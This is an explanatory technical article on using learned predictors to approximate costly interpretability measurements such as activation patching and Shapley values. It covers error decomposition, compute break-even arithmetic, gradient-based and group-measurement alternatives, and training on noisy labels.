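# Predicting costly interpretability measurements with learned models: what accuracy is lost and what false patterns appear

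## Costly measurements and what it means to predict them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone who has a copy of the network can record every number along the way. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from those internal numbers. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher alters one internal part, runs the network again and records how the output changes. A single experiment takes a fraction of a second on a small model. Repeating it across a large language model takes far more computing time, because the model has many parts and the effect of altering each one can differ from one text to the next.

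One way to reduce the computation is to run the full experiment on a sample of cases and train a faster model to predict the remaining results. Engineers have done this with slow simulations since the 1980s. Whether the predictions are trustworthy depends partly on the faster model and partly on the experiment it approximates.

### Activations and components

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position carries a long vector of numbers through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read from and add to. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then,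 leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. Attention consists of several heads working side by side, and they mainly move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. A component is any such part whose output a researcher can record and replace, from a whole layer down to one neuron. The numbers that a component puts out on a particular text are its activations.

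### Activation patching

Recording activations does not show which of them the output depends on. Activation patching tests this by substitution. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", which a competent model continues with "France" and "Italy". Somewhere inside the model the two runs must differ in a way that carries the identity of the city. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks the search for that place into three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output:

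1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt and note a score, here the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France".
3. Run the Paris prompt again, overwrite the activation of one component at one position with the value saved from the Rome run, let the later layers compute as usual, and note the score again.

The effect of the patch is the change in score from the second run to the third. If the score is −6 on the plain Paris prompt and +4 after the patch, the effect is 10, and replacing the activation was enough to change the answer to Italy. If the score stays at −6, the model either stores the relevant information elsewhere or has a second copy that outweighs the patched one.

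Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched activations in a transformer that classifies sounds. They fed it a recording of rain and replaced the output of its first MLP with the activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The predicted class changed to "vacuum cleaner", whose logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753. Patching the second or the third MLP alone also changed the prediction.

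The first two passes are shared by all components, but each patch needs another pass of its own. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) therefore estimates that patching $k$ components on $n$ pairs of prompts requires on the order of $nk$ forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculated the number for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for one pair of prompts. Models have far more neurons than heads, and *AtP* (2024) notes that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of patchable parts. Researchers may also want to test the connections between components, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that each of these tests also takes another forward pass.

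### Attribution patching

Nanda's remedy, which he developed while at the AI company Anthropic, was to treat the patch as a small nudge and to estimate its effect from a slope. Let $a$ be the activation on the original prompt, $\delta$ the difference between the replacement and $a$, and $M$ the score as a function of the activation. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a),$$

and attribution patching estimates it by

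$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

the slope of the score at $a$ multiplied by the distance to the replacement. A backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, yields the slopes for all components together. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every component in the model. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward one, so the bill is about four runs instead of 120,000, and Nanda's estimate of a 30,000-fold speedup for GPT-2 XL follows from that ratio.

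The estimate is exact when the score changes along a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error in the general case as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, its curvature. A one-number example shows the size the error can reach. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the distance is 2, so the estimate is 4, and the curvature term supplies exactly the missing 4.

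In a real network, most of the curvature comes from the layers downstream of the patch. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature differed from the curvature at the patched component by factors of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Looking at a component alone is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust its estimate. In Nanda's experience, the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for a whole residual stream.

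A residual is the exact measurement of an item minus the estimate for that item. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that residuals are often regular enough for a few exact measurements to correct many estimates.

### The Shapley value

A patch changes one component and leaves the others as they were, so it divides credit poorly when components depend on or can substitute for one another. The Shapley value instead considers every combination of components. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing a group's gains among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

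In interpretability the players are features of the input or components of the network. With $d$ players, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the players in the set $S$ are present. The value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the amount player $i$ adds to a group $S$ that doesn't include it. The binomial coefficient counts such groups with the same size as $S$, so dividing by it averages over them. The factor $1/d$ then averages over the possible sizes.

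If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, $v$ is 0 with neither head and 1 otherwise. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time gives both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, each head adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to the group that already contains the other, so each receives the average, ½.

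Calculating Shapley values exactly requires $2^d$ evaluations of $v$. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) treats attention heads as the players, switches each one off with a gate, and has to estimate their Shapley values by sampling. The 12 heads in one layer of the smallest GPT-2 form 4,096 subsets, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) notes, and the 144 heads of the whole model form more than $10^{43}$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 players, or roughly a million evaluations. Beyond that, researchers add the players one at a time in random order and record how much each one changes $v$. The average over $m$ such orderings is an unbiased estimate whose variance is proportional to $1/m$, so halving the typical error takes four times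 as many orderings.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on labelled texts, keeps the activations from one layer and fits the probe to the labels. Barez and colleagues trace the method's popularity to a series of studies between about 2015 and 2018 that tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. Cirillo and colleagues describe a more recent case in which linear probes on a speech recogniser distinguished word categories with 85.6% accuracy by the last layer of its encoder. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information, but an intervention such as patching is needed to determine whether the network uses it.

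A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few non-zero entries, in the hope that each entry, or feature, will track a single concept. The encoder is itself a learned model that predicts the result of a slower calculation.

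The costs of these methods, in runs of the network under study, differ by many orders of magnitude:

| Method | What it supplies | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effects of $k$ components on one pair of prompts | $k + 2$ |
| Attribution patching | Estimates of the same $k$ effects | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Shapley value, exact | Credit for $d$ players on one input | $2^d$ |
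| Shapley value, $m$ random orderings | Estimates of the same credit | about $m \times d$ |
| Probe | A predicted label for each text | 1 per training text, then 1 per new text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature values for each text | 1 per training text, then 1 per new text |

Sparse autoencoders take little compute to apply, but they greatly increase the number of components to patch. Li and colleagues used autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta with 32 attention heads per layer. Measuring the causal effect of every feature therefore takes thousands of times more patches than measuring the effect of every head.

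### Paying once for many answers

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two general options for repeating the same calculation over many items. A researcher can perform it separately for each item or train a model to predict the result from the item. They and others call the second option amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading one large expense over many later uses. The method that performs the full calculation is the reference procedure, and one run of it on one item is a full-cost measurement. The model trained to predict its results is a learned predictor, or surrogate. If a full-cost measurement takes $c$ units of compute, measuring all $N$ items takes $Nc$. Amortizing takes $nc$ to measure a sample of $n$ items, plus the compute for training and a small amount for each of the remaining predictions.

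Li and colleagues amortized activation patching by training a model to predict its results. They ran patching experiments on a language model and recorded each result as a short text describing whether the model's output had changed and what it had become. They then fine-tuned a second language model to produce that text from the prompt, the location of the patch and the replacement vector. The fine-tuned model predicts the result of a new patch without anyone running the experiment, but its predictions are coarser than the original measurement because they omit the numerical size of the effect.

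A learned predictor falls between measuring everything and applying a formula such as attribution patching, which needs no training or exact measurements. The formula's error comes from the curvature of the network, and the formula alone cannot become more accurate as exact results accumulate. A learned predictor can, because similar items often have similar answers. For example, if the gradient always understates the effect of one particular head, a predictor can learn this from examples. But the predictor can also be badly wrong on a prompt unlike any in its sample, while the formula would do no worse than usual because it doesn't depend on a sample.

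The practice has two separate origins. The first is in statistics. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), Jerome Sacks, William Welch, Toby Mitchell and Henry Wynn studied simulation programs too slow to run more than a few times. They modelled the program's output as a random function whose values at nearby inputs are similar, ran the program at carefully chosen inputs, and interpolated between the results with a stated uncertainty at every untried point. Statisticians came to call such a model an emulator. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), added a separate term for the gap that remains between a simulation and the physical system even at the simulation's best settings. The second origin is in cognitive science, and the word "amortized" came from there. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman, in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic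 Reasoning* (2014), proposed that a mind facing many related questions about probabilities reuses earlier computations. Machine-learning researchers use the term for networks that produce in one pass what would otherwise take a separate calculation for each item.

### Two kinds of error

Kennedy and O'Hagan's extra term has a counterpart in interpretability. Let $t(x)$ be the target quantity for item $x$, meaning what the researcher actually wants to know, $r(x)$ the result of the reference procedure and $p(x)$ the prediction. Then

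$$p(x) - t(x) = \bigl[p(x) - r(x)\bigr] + \bigl[r(x) - t(x)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the predictor's error relative to the reference procedure. Researchers can estimate it by running the procedure on held-out items, and a predictor that agrees closely with the procedure on those items has high fidelity. The second bracket is the reference procedure's error relative to the target. Comparing $p$ with $r$ gives no information about this error, because the comparison does not involve $t$.

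Some language models contain backup heads, which are attention heads that do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. When a researcher overwrites its output, the backup restores 1.4, so the patching experiment records a drop of only 0.6. If a predictor trained on such experiments also returns 0.6 on every held-out prompt, it matches the measurement perfectly, but both figures understate the head's normal contribution by 1.4. More training data of the same kind would not correct this error.

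However, 0.6 may be the right number. If the question is what happens to the output when someone disables only this head, patching measures the target exactly and the second bracket is zero. Whether the reference procedure is right depends on the question, so a researcher has to settle the question before the fidelity score can mean much.

Several choices in a patching experiment affect what it measures. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components that must both work for a behaviour to appear. Copying one component's correct activation into a run on a corrupted prompt restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so the component looks irrelevant. Copying its corrupted activation into a correct run breaks the behaviour, so it looks essential. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and of corrupted input could alter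 the conclusions, and reported tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states unlike those of normal use. For Shapley values, the difficult choice is how to define a feature's absence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) groups the competing definitions by how they handle the absent feature. It uses amortization to compare them on equal terms, so that differences between the resulting explanations reflect the definitions rather than the algorithms usually used to compute them.

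The reference procedure is often itself an approximation of something nobody can compute. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a predictor of Shapley values for text classifiers, which was compared with sampled estimates because the exact values were infeasible to compute. On a set of Yelp reviews, the predictor's scores correlated with the estimates at 0.61. Random noise in the estimates lowers this correlation, so the predictor may agree with the exact values better than 0.61 suggests. The comparison would not have revealed a systematic bias in the estimates. Covert and colleagues show that noise and bias also affect training differently. Noise in the measurements tends to average out and mainly slows learning, whereas the predictor learns to reproduce a bias.

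## Deciding whether a learned predictor is worth building

Most of the cost of a learned predictor comes before its first useful answer. Besides the training labels and the training itself, the researcher pays for a second sample of measurements to audit the predictor. If a full-cost measurement costs $c$ and a prediction costs $p$, the predictor has paid for itself once the number of items reaches

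$$N^* = \frac{\text{cost of labels} + \text{cost of audit} + \text{cost of training}}{c-p}.$$

We measure compute in units of one full measurement, so $c = 1$. Suppose the researcher measures 2,000 items for training labels and 300 for the audit, training uses as much compute as 100 measurements, and each prediction uses 0.01 units. The predictor then requires 2,400 units up front and saves 0.99 units per prediction, so it breaks even after about 2,424 predictions.

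A predictor is not worth building for 2,424 items, however, because the researcher has already measured 2,300 of them directly and the predictor supplies only the other 124. For 10,000 items, the predictor route takes 2,500 units instead of 10,000, and for 100,000 items it takes 3,400, a 29-fold reduction. The predictor also has to work on those items. If the researcher moves on to another network, the old labels describe the wrong model and the count of items generally starts again.

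The formula assumes that the alternative to predicting is running the full reference procedure on every item. Often a method that uses less compute is good enough. If a reduced run of the procedure is equally accurate with a tenth of the compute, each prediction saves only 0.09 of a full run, and the break-even point rises to about 26,700 items. A researcher who discovers this early enough can also make the labels with the reduced run, which lowers the upfront compute to 330 full runs and the break-even point to about 3,700 items. Even then, the predictor can never use less than a tenth of the compute of the reduced run.

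### Taking fewer samples

For Shapley values estimated from random orderings, a cheaper run is always available, because the researcher chooses how many orderings to draw. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of that number, a predictor whose error is $e$ times that of the full-cost run has a rival that costs only $1/e^2$ and is just as accurate. With the outlay of 2,400 from the example, the break-even points are:

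| Predictor's error, as a multiple of the full-cost run's error | Cost of a sampled run with the same error | Break-even number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,424 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| 3.2 | 0.1 | about 26,700 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | never |

A predictor in the last row can still seem accurate. If the true values vary across items with a standard deviation of 1 and the full run has an error of 0.05, a predictor with an error of 0.5 explains 75% of the variance. But drawing a hundredth of the usual orderings would be just as accurate for the same compute per item, and it needs no labels or training.

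This saving is possible only when the reference procedure averages over random draws. Patching one component on one pair of prompts involves no sampling, so there are no draws to cut. But a researcher who wants a component's average effect over many prompts can use fewer prompts, and the same arithmetic applies.

### Estimates from gradients

For patching effects, the obvious alternative to a learned predictor is attribution patching, which takes about four runs for all components together, but its accuracy varies widely. Zhang and Wang tested it on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the smallest and largest true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images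 and written instructions. On Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the two methods correlated at 0.946. On Physical Intelligence's π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for what the paper calls directional perturbations, where activation patching found a negative effect. A researcher can't tell whether attribution patching is accurate on a particular model without running some exact patches on it.

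*AtP*, the 2024 paper by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, traced many of the worst misses to two causes and introduced a variant, AtP\*, that reduces both. One cause is saturation, which occurs because the function that converts an attention head's scores into weights flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a token's score is 8 above that of its only competitor, giving it a weight of 0.9997, and the patch removes this lead, reducing the weight to 0.5. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.003, because the slope at the starting point is about 0.0003. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

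The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may add 5.0 to the score directly and subtract 4.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 2%, the estimate shrinks to 0.002 and the component is missed. AtP\* runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 5.0. The benefit shrinks when the researcher averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular ones.

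Kramár and colleagues used these estimates to decide what to patch. The researcher patches the components with the largest estimated effects, which exposes any overestimates among them. In the GPT-2 XL example, which has 120,000 combinations of head and position, attribution patching plus exact patches of the 1,000 largest estimates takes about 1,004 runs. A learned predictor meant to find the most important components has to compete with that figure.

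Sorting by estimated effect can miss important components whose estimates are small, so the paper adds a statistical upper bound on the effects of missed components. The researcher patches random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, a significance test compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives a bound such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect larger than $\theta$". Testing more subsets lowers the bound. The method relies on the effects of the components in a subset roughly adding up, an assumption that fails for backup heads. The experiments covered models of up to 12 billion parameters. They judged the estimates by their ranking, so they don't establish how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

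Relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, but Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Its rules treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalization step, which makes those operations linear. They tested it in eight models on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

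The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and each architecture needs its own choice of rules. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Correlation also does not test the scale of the estimates, since estimates that were all four times too small would still correlate perfectly with the true values. Zhang and Wang did not test relevance patching, but they found that GIM, another method that modifies the backward pass, was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. However, GIM's designers intended it for the connections between components, which is not how Zhang and Wang used it.

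Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the missing curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. A Hessian-vector product supplies this term without calculating the whole matrix $H$. The remaining error comes from higher-order terms, and dividing the patch into $K$ smaller steps reduces it by a factor of about $K^2$. For example, if $M(a) = a^3$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 26. The slope alone gives 6, and the curvature term raises the estimate to 18. Two steps, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, give 24, so the remaining error falls from 8 to 2.

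On indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, the single-step correction reduced the error on the top five components from 20% to 8%, and using five steps reduced it to under 4%. On factual recall, the error stayed between 32% and 64% in all five models, even with five steps. On the small model Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

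The extra computation is harder to justify. Attribution patching covers every component with one backward pass, but the curvature term needs a separate calculation for each component. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the single-step version and ten for five steps. An exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass, which needs less computation than a single backward pass. On this count, a researcher who can run the exact patch would do better to run it. Zhang and Wang also report that correcting only the heads with a high "reliability score" gives 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation. But that score is the curvature term divided by the original estimate, so calculating it for a head already requires calculating the correction. Unless the score can be obtained with less computation, the 28% leaves out much of the work.

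### Patching components in groups

With some models, a researcher can run inputs but not calculate gradients, and some outcomes, such as whether a long answer is correct, have no useful gradient. In these cases, changing several components at once can still reduce the number of runs. If switching off heads 2 and 5 together lowers the score by 3, then their effects add up to 3, assuming they don't interact. Each further group gives another equation. Solving for $N$ unknown effects normally takes $N$ equations, but far fewer are enough if only $k$ of the effects are large. According to the theory of compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing signals that are mostly zero, the number needed is on the order of $k\log(N/k)$. With 5 important heads among 1,024, that is about 27, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem.

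Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this approach to find the attention heads behind abilities such as arithmetic and writing code. They switched off random sets of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and fitted a regression that favours solutions in which most heads have no effect. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method was about as accurate as switching heads off one by one and needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations. Switching off as few as five of the identified heads lowered performance on the relevant benchmark by up to 60%.

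In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) tested group measurements on a small transformer where all 32 effects could also be measured individually. The effects estimated from twelve group measurements had a correlation of 0.989 with the individual measurements. The conditions were favourable because the four largest effects accounted for 98% of the sum of squared effects. If many components each have a small effect, grouping no longer reduces the number of measurements needed.

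Interactions are a more serious problem. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, Erramilli found that removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one by 0.463, and removing their eight backups lowered it by 0.350. If these effects simply added, removing both groups would have lowered the lead by 0.813, but it fell by 1.869. More group measurements would not fix this while the fitted equation only adds effects together. Erramilli added terms for pairs of groups, which raised the share of variance explained on unseen combinations from 75% to 91%. But pair terms need a lot of computation when the components are not already sorted into groups, because 64 components have 2,016 possible pairs. On a test of how Qwen-2.5-7B refuses requests, the additive equation already explained 98% of the variance, and pair terms gave no detectable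 improvement. Erramilli advises starting with the simplest equation, testing it on combinations left out of the fit, and adding terms only if it fails there.

Where gradients are available, a few group measurements can also be used to rescale attribution patching estimates. In Erramilli's small transformer, multiplying all the estimates by one number fitted on eight measurements raised the variance explained from 82% to about 95%. Zhang and colleagues project that more elaborate corrections break even at 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting average effects and at 1,900 to 24,000 prompts for learning which components to measure.

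Both group methods estimate one effect per component for a whole set of prompts, so they do not show how a head's effect varies between prompts. A researcher who needs per-prompt effects for thousands of prompts has a better reason to train a predictor.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Physicists have faced the same choice between a learned model and a run of the original method that uses less compute, and many compared the learned model against the wrong alternative. Fluid equations describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change over space and time. A standard solver approximates these quantities on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to produce the solutions faster.

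In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that solved a fluid-related equation with machine learning and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They checked the titles of papers published since 2016 by 258 researchers, then all papers that cited either of two key articles. The search ended on April 1, 2023 and produced 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria. They excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods, because earlier work had shown that standard solvers outperform them on this kind of problem.

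Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each comparison was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the solver was efficient for the problem. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) failed at least one check, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. A common fault was to time the network against the high-precision solver that had produced its training data, even though that solver would also run far faster on a coarser grid.

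They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard solver did better in seven. One claimed speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7. A network reported as 24 times faster was actually 10 times slower, and one reported as 80 times faster was slightly slower. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The speed comparisons also left out the time needed to generate training data and train the networks, and including it would make the networks look worse.

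Published results are also a biased sample. Of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster or used less compute, 80% said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared these with 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors had reason to expect their method to be less efficient. Only 8% of those mentioned relative efficiency in the abstract. A new predictor's speedup will therefore probably be smaller than the published ones.

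### Equal error and equal total cost

The same two mistakes are easy to make in interpretability. A researcher can time a predictor against Shapley estimates that use far more orderings than are needed to match the predictor's accuracy, or against patching one component at a time when gradients or group measurements would have been good enough. Comparing methods at equal error and equal total compute avoids both mistakes. The predictor's total includes the compute used for its labels, its audit and any discarded training runs. Covert and colleagues made such compute-matched comparisons for Shapley values.

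In the example with 10,000 items, the predictor route takes as much compute as 2,500 full measurements, or 0.25 per item. The same compute would cover a quarter of the usual orderings on every item, with twice the error of the full run. Sampling fewer orderings is therefore better if the predictor's error is more than twice that of the full run. With 100,000 items, the predictor route takes only 0.034 full measurements per item. A sampled run with that much compute has 5.4 times the error of the full run, so a much less accurate predictor would still be better than sampling.

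A researcher can do part of this comparison before collecting 2,000 labels. Measuring fifty items in full is enough to roughly estimate the errors of attribution patching, relevance patching and a run with fewer samples, and those items can go into the training set afterwards. Training a first predictor on a few hundred labels then shows whether its error is falling fast enough to drop below that of the best untrained method. If one of the untrained methods is already accurate enough for the question, the researcher can use it instead of a learned predictor.

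## Making training labels and fitting the predictor

A researcher can train a predictor using measurements computed in full as labels. If the measured quantity is defined as the solution to a minimization problem, the researcher can also train the predictor without labels, by having it minimize the same function. Both approaches work for Shapley values. Activation patching needs labels because a patching effect is defined as a difference between two scores, not as the solution to a minimization problem.

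### Training without labels

Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem. Suppose someone gives each player a number and estimates a group's score by adding up its members' numbers. The Shapley values are the numbers that make these estimates as accurate as possible, with extra weight on very small and very large groups. In symbols, they minimize

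$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

under the condition that all the values add up to $v([d])-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the scores with everyone and with no one present. In the earlier example of two attention heads, either of which is enough for the right answer, the sum covers only the two single-head groups, and each scores 1. The two values should both be as close to 1 as possible but must add up to 1, so each head gets ½, as before.

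KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, solves this problem for one input at a time from a random sample of groups. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained one network to solve it for all inputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an input, an output class and a random group $S$ of features, with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$.
2. Run the network on the input to get a predicted value for every feature.
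3. If the predictions don't add up to the required total, spread the difference equally over the features.
4. Run the model under study with only the features in $S$ present, and compare the change in its score with the sum of the predicted values for $S$.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

No step uses a known Shapley value, but with enough data and a flexible enough network, predicting the exact Shapley values minimizes this loss. The correction in step 3 always brings the predictions closer to the true values. If the network predicts 0.7 and 0.5 for the two heads, the total is 0.2 too high, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each. This gives 0.6 and 0.4 and reduces the summed squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. Training on one random group per input gives a noisy signal, so for tabular data Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 groups per input and paired each group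 with its complement.

On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per input to match the accuracy of one pass of FastSHAP, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 146 minutes on Imagenette, which has larger ones. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on Imagenette. At those speeds, FastSHAP's total time, including training, falls below KernelSHAP's after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. These timings use KernelSHAP's default settings and don't compare the methods at equal accuracy. Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for images.

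FastSHAP also needs a rule for what the model outputs when features are absent. By default, it uses a second network trained to predict the model's output from partly masked inputs. Any errors in that network change the quantity FastSHAP learns, and training FastSHAP longer doesn't remove those errors.

### Noise and bias in the labels

Earlier work recommended training on exact or nearly exact labels, which take a lot of computation to produce. Covert and colleagues showed that very noisy labels can be enough if they are right on average.

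Suppose an item's true value is 4 and its label is 3 or 5 equally often. Predicting 4 gives an average squared error of 1 against the labels, the lowest possible, while predicting 5 gives 2. If the label is instead 4 or 6 equally often, 5 has the lowest error against the labels, and collecting more of them only brings the prediction closer to that wrong value.

For a whole set of items, let $N$ be the average variance of the labels around their own mean, and $B$ the average squared distance from that mean to the true value. Let $\tilde L$ be the average squared difference between the predictions and fresh labels, and $L$ the true squared error, which the researcher cannot observe. Covert and colleagues proved that

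$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}-\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2\;\le\;L\;\le\;\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}+\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The quantity $\tilde L-N$ is the squared distance from the predictions to the labels' mean. That mean is a distance $\sqrt B$ from the truth, and the two differences can add up or partly cancel.

Suppose the noisy loss is 0.050 and the noise is 0.040. Without bias, the true error is exactly $0.050-0.040=0.010$. If the squared bias is 0.0025, the two distances are $\sqrt{0.010}=0.10$ and $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, so the true error lies between $(0.10-0.05)^2=0.0025$ and $(0.10+0.05)^2=0.0225$.

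Measuring some items twice with independent random draws gives an estimate of $N$, which is half the average squared difference between the two results. This doesn't reveal the bias, because both runs share it. The formula also requires labels that weren't used in training, because a large network can memorize the noise in its training labels, and its training loss then falls below $N$ while its true error gets worse. Covert and colleagues therefore decided when to stop training by checking the predictor against a separate set of equally noisy labels.

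Noise still slows training. For a linear predictor, the excess loss after $T$ training steps is provably at most proportional to the sum of the noise and a constant, divided by $T+1$. When the noise is the larger term, doubling it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to guarantee a given excess loss.

Processing the labels can also turn noise that would average out into bias. If a component's true effect is 0 and its estimates are +1 and −1 equally often, the signed labels average 0, but their absolute values average 1. A researcher interested in absolute effects should therefore train on signed labels and take absolute values of the predictions.

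### Results with noisy labels

Covert and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and estimated the patches' Shapley values with KernelSHAP, using as few as 512 random groups of patches per image. For comparison, they ran KernelSHAP with a million groups on 100 images. The predictor trained on the 512-group labels was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 groups, roughly 40 times as many. Across the label qualities they tried, the predictors matched KernelSHAP runs of 10,000 to 40,000 groups.

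They also compared the methods at equal total compute. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 groups per image, while the predictor's labels used 2,257 and the remaining compute went to training. The predictor had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to about 10,000 images. Every training image already had its own noisy estimate, so the predictor was improving those estimates by using what similar images had in common. It was also accurate on images it had not seen.

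In the earlier example, setting up a new predictor took 2,400 units of compute, including one unit for each of the 2,000 training labels. If labels that took a fortieth of the compute were good enough, all 2,000 would take 50 units and the total would fall to 450.

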